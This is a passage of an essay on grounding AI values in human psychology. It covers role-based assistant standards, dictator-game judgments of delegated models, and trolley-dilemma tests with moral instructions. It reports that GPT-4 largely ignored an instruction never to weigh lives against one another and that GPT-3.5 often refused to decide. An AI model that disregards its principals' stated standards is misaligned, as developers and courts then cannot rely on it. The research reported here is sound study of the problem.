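Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by thinking about what AI systems are for. Ordinary morality already varies with a person's job. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter, but shouldn't favour her when he marks exams. They propose that an AI system should likewise follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They give a rough description of that ideal. A good assistant

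- admits when it doesn't know what someone wants,
- helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best,
- respects people's values and lets them develop without manipulating them, and
- refuses to harm others on a user's behalf.

Among Schwartz's values, most people give a high priority to benevolence towards those close to them. A payroll model with that priority might favour the manager's old friend, or whichever employee it talks to most. Schwartz's values also include power, pleasure and excitement, which have no obvious place in the job. Participants in ValueCompass seem to have reasoned similarly when they marked wealth as irrelevant to an AI assistant.

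The proposal also changes how to interpret human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they enjoyed it, though researchers usually describe these ratings as preferences. A rater can enjoy a flattering answer and still give it a lower rating. On this reading, developers already train models towards the standards of a role, and use preferences as data about those standards.

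Someone still has to define an AI system's role, and if a fraudster defined it alone, a good assistant would be one that was good at fraud. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. In one of their examples, most users would happily have a model write copyrighted stories for them, but the copyright holders might get a veto. They expect people to agree more easily on a few rules for each kind of system than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Where people can't agree and the system affects hardly anyone else, each group can have its own rules. The proposal is harder to apply to systems that harm outsiders, because it then depends on bargaining that is fair to people with little power, which is difficult to arrange.

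According to Geoff Keeling's PhilPeople page, he and Gabriel argued in 2025 that one ideal of good assistance, being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when a system serves several parties in different settings. For example, a payroll assistant that helps a manager save money may harm an employee, and the ideal doesn't settle how much harm is too much.

### What people expect when a model divides money

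People seem to judge a model by different standards when it acts for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (January 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated 11 ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. The four-point rating scale ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so the ratings measure what participants believed others find appropriate.

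Both groups rated an equal split highest. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits lower when a model had made them, including every split that gave the recipient less than half. The largest difference was 0.21, for giving £4, which is about a third of the gap between adjacent ratings.

Human behaviour in dictator games is an awkward standard for testing a model. A model that gave away £3 out of £10 would be close to the human average, but people would judge it more harshly than they judge one another.

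The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. For offers of half or less, their answers did not reliably depend on whether the offer came from a person or from a model acting for one. For offers above half, participants considered refusal more appropriate if a model had made the offer. The researchers suggest this is because such a model is being unfair to its own user, whose money it is giving away. That would apply to the small models that offered more than 60%. Participants did not reliably object to a model refusing offers on a person's behalf.

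Participants may have been reacting partly to delegation rather than to AI. In the model condition, a person had handed the decision to a model, but no group rated a person who handed it to another human. Participants rated even the equal split 0.20 lower when a model made it, which suggests that they disliked the delegation itself. People's judgments of what is appropriate can also differ from their behavior. In an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, players refused generous offers from an AI less often than the same offers from a person, although those players interacted repeatedly. People outside Britain and the United States may also hold different norms.

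### Telling a model which moral principle to follow

If the right standard isn't majority opinion, a developer could try stating the standard in the prompt. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested this with courts in mind. Judges have to apply the law, which may conflict with most people's intuitions. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, holds that human dignity forbids weighing lives against one another, so it struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people in a building. A German judge's AI assistant should respect that principle even if public opinion is against it.

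The researchers gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem, and repeated each one 25 to 100 times per setting. With no moral instruction, the models sacrificed the smaller number of people in 64% of answers, compared with 52% for human respondents. The human figures are rough because some come from published experiments and others from neal.fun, a website where people answer absurd trolley problems for entertainment.

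The models differed widely around their average. GPT-4 sacrificed the smaller number 79% of the time and o3-mini 76%. The published totals imply about 54% for GPT-3.5, which looks very human, but the researchers counted its refusals to decide (24% of cases) as decisions not to intervene. Its answers to individual dilemmas also often differed from people's.

The models overestimated how willing people would be to make the sacrifice, and this error accounts for some of the gap. Their own answers showed even greater willingness than those estimates.

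The researchers then added one of three instructions. The table shows how often two of the models chose to sacrifice the smaller number.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |
| Balance dignity against lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Never weigh lives against one another | 70% | 13% |

GPT-4 came closest to people's answers under the ban on weighing lives, because it mostly did not follow the ban. When asked for balance, it chose to sacrifice people more often. The older GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 69% of cases under the ban and 80% when asked for balance. Only o3-mini followed the ban, and its answers then moved further from people's, from 24 percentage points above the human average to 39 below it.

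These results occur because people don't apply either principle consistently. In trolley problems, they pull the lever but refuse to push the man. A model that faithfully follows one principle will therefore differ from them in many cases, so a developer has to choose whether the model should follow a stated standard or resemble the public, and for a court, following the standard matters more.

The same choice arises with newer models. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of the study's journal version, which adds four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human respondents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the moral instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number and hardly responded to the instructions. The researchers conclude that instructions can't yet fully align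 a model's advice with the convictions of a population or its legislature.

A paragraph about dignity is a very abstract instruction, while legal doctrine is more detailed. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks*, therefore tested how strongly models are constrained when they must reason from established doctrine, as human judges do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment researchers have neglected law as a source of standards. Law has an advantage over a survey average because people can find out who made a rule, argue about it in public and get it changed. But laws can be unjust, and they leave most everyday decisions open.

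### Why human judgement remains necessary

All of these alternatives still depend on human judgement. Philosophers test the principle that we should always save the greatest number by imagining a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous, and most philosophers take the reaction as evidence against the principle, or at least against applying it without limits. If human reactions carried no weight, the case would not count against the principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour formal theories of moral reasoning for their precision, but accept that people will ultimately have to evaluate those theories against human judgements.

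Defenders of psychology can also answer the complaint about bias, because researchers can collect more than quick reactions. They can show people both descriptions of Ana and Ben's bonuses and ask whether they want to revise their ratings, or bring employees together and record what they accept after hearing one another. These are still psychological methods, and their results are much closer to what people would stand by.

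One psychological theory, resource-rational contractualism, holds that moral thinking aims at what people would agree to if they could bargain, and that we use rules and other shortcuts because real bargaining takes too long. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could help to identify principles for AI. Without impartiality, the theory might describe the bargain that a powerful employer would get out of a desperate employee.

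The is-ought objection also applies to considered judgements, since a group can deliberate carefully and still be wrong. But the same is true of philosophers, judges and legislators. The objection is therefore a reason to keep any standard open to correction, rather than a reason to ignore psychologists in particular.

### Target, evidence and diagnostic tool

The dispute is easier to handle if we separate three uses of human data. Developers can train a model until its scores match people's. They can treat the data as evidence about which standard to adopt. Or they can compare the model with people to find behaviour that needs explaining.

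Using human scores as a target requires all three premises of the argument for matching, and the objections weaken this use more than any other. It makes sense when the model's job is to imitate people, for instance to predict how employees will react to a new bonus scheme. Such a model should also reproduce the employees' framing effects. For an assistant that decides on the bonuses, the developer would need a separate reason for copying each human tendency.

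Using psychological findings as evidence is less demanding. If staff say in a survey that training a colleague should count for something, the manager has a reason to reconsider paying by output alone, and can weigh it against other reasons. Measurement invariance doesn't matter at this stage, because nobody is measuring the model. The survey still has to be good, and it should include people like Ben.

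To be useful for diagnosis, a comparison with human psychology only has to show where to look. Without moral instructions, for example, GPT-4 would hardly ever push the man off the footbridge, but it almost always chose to kill the healthy patient in the transplant dilemma. No familiar moral theory recommends that combination, and it stands out against human reactions. The cause may be partly the wording. To give every dilemma the same form, the researchers added sentences such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients", which makes an operation sound like a trolley problem. A tester could remove the sentence and ask again. If GPT-4 then spared the patient, the fault would lie in the prompt, though a hospital would still want to know that one sentence could change the answer.

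Developers should also investigate other departures from human patterns. When models punish unfairness far more severely than people do, a developer should find out why before letting them moderate a forum. Sometimes the model's behaviour will be better than the human pattern. For example, the order in which evidence is presented in a criminal case can sway people, and a model that ignored the order would be an improvement.

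A comparison with people can't detect faults that the model shares with them. If managers and a model both give men slightly larger bonuses for the same work, their scores will match. To find that bias, a tester has to change the name on the file from Ben to Beth and see whether the bonus changes.
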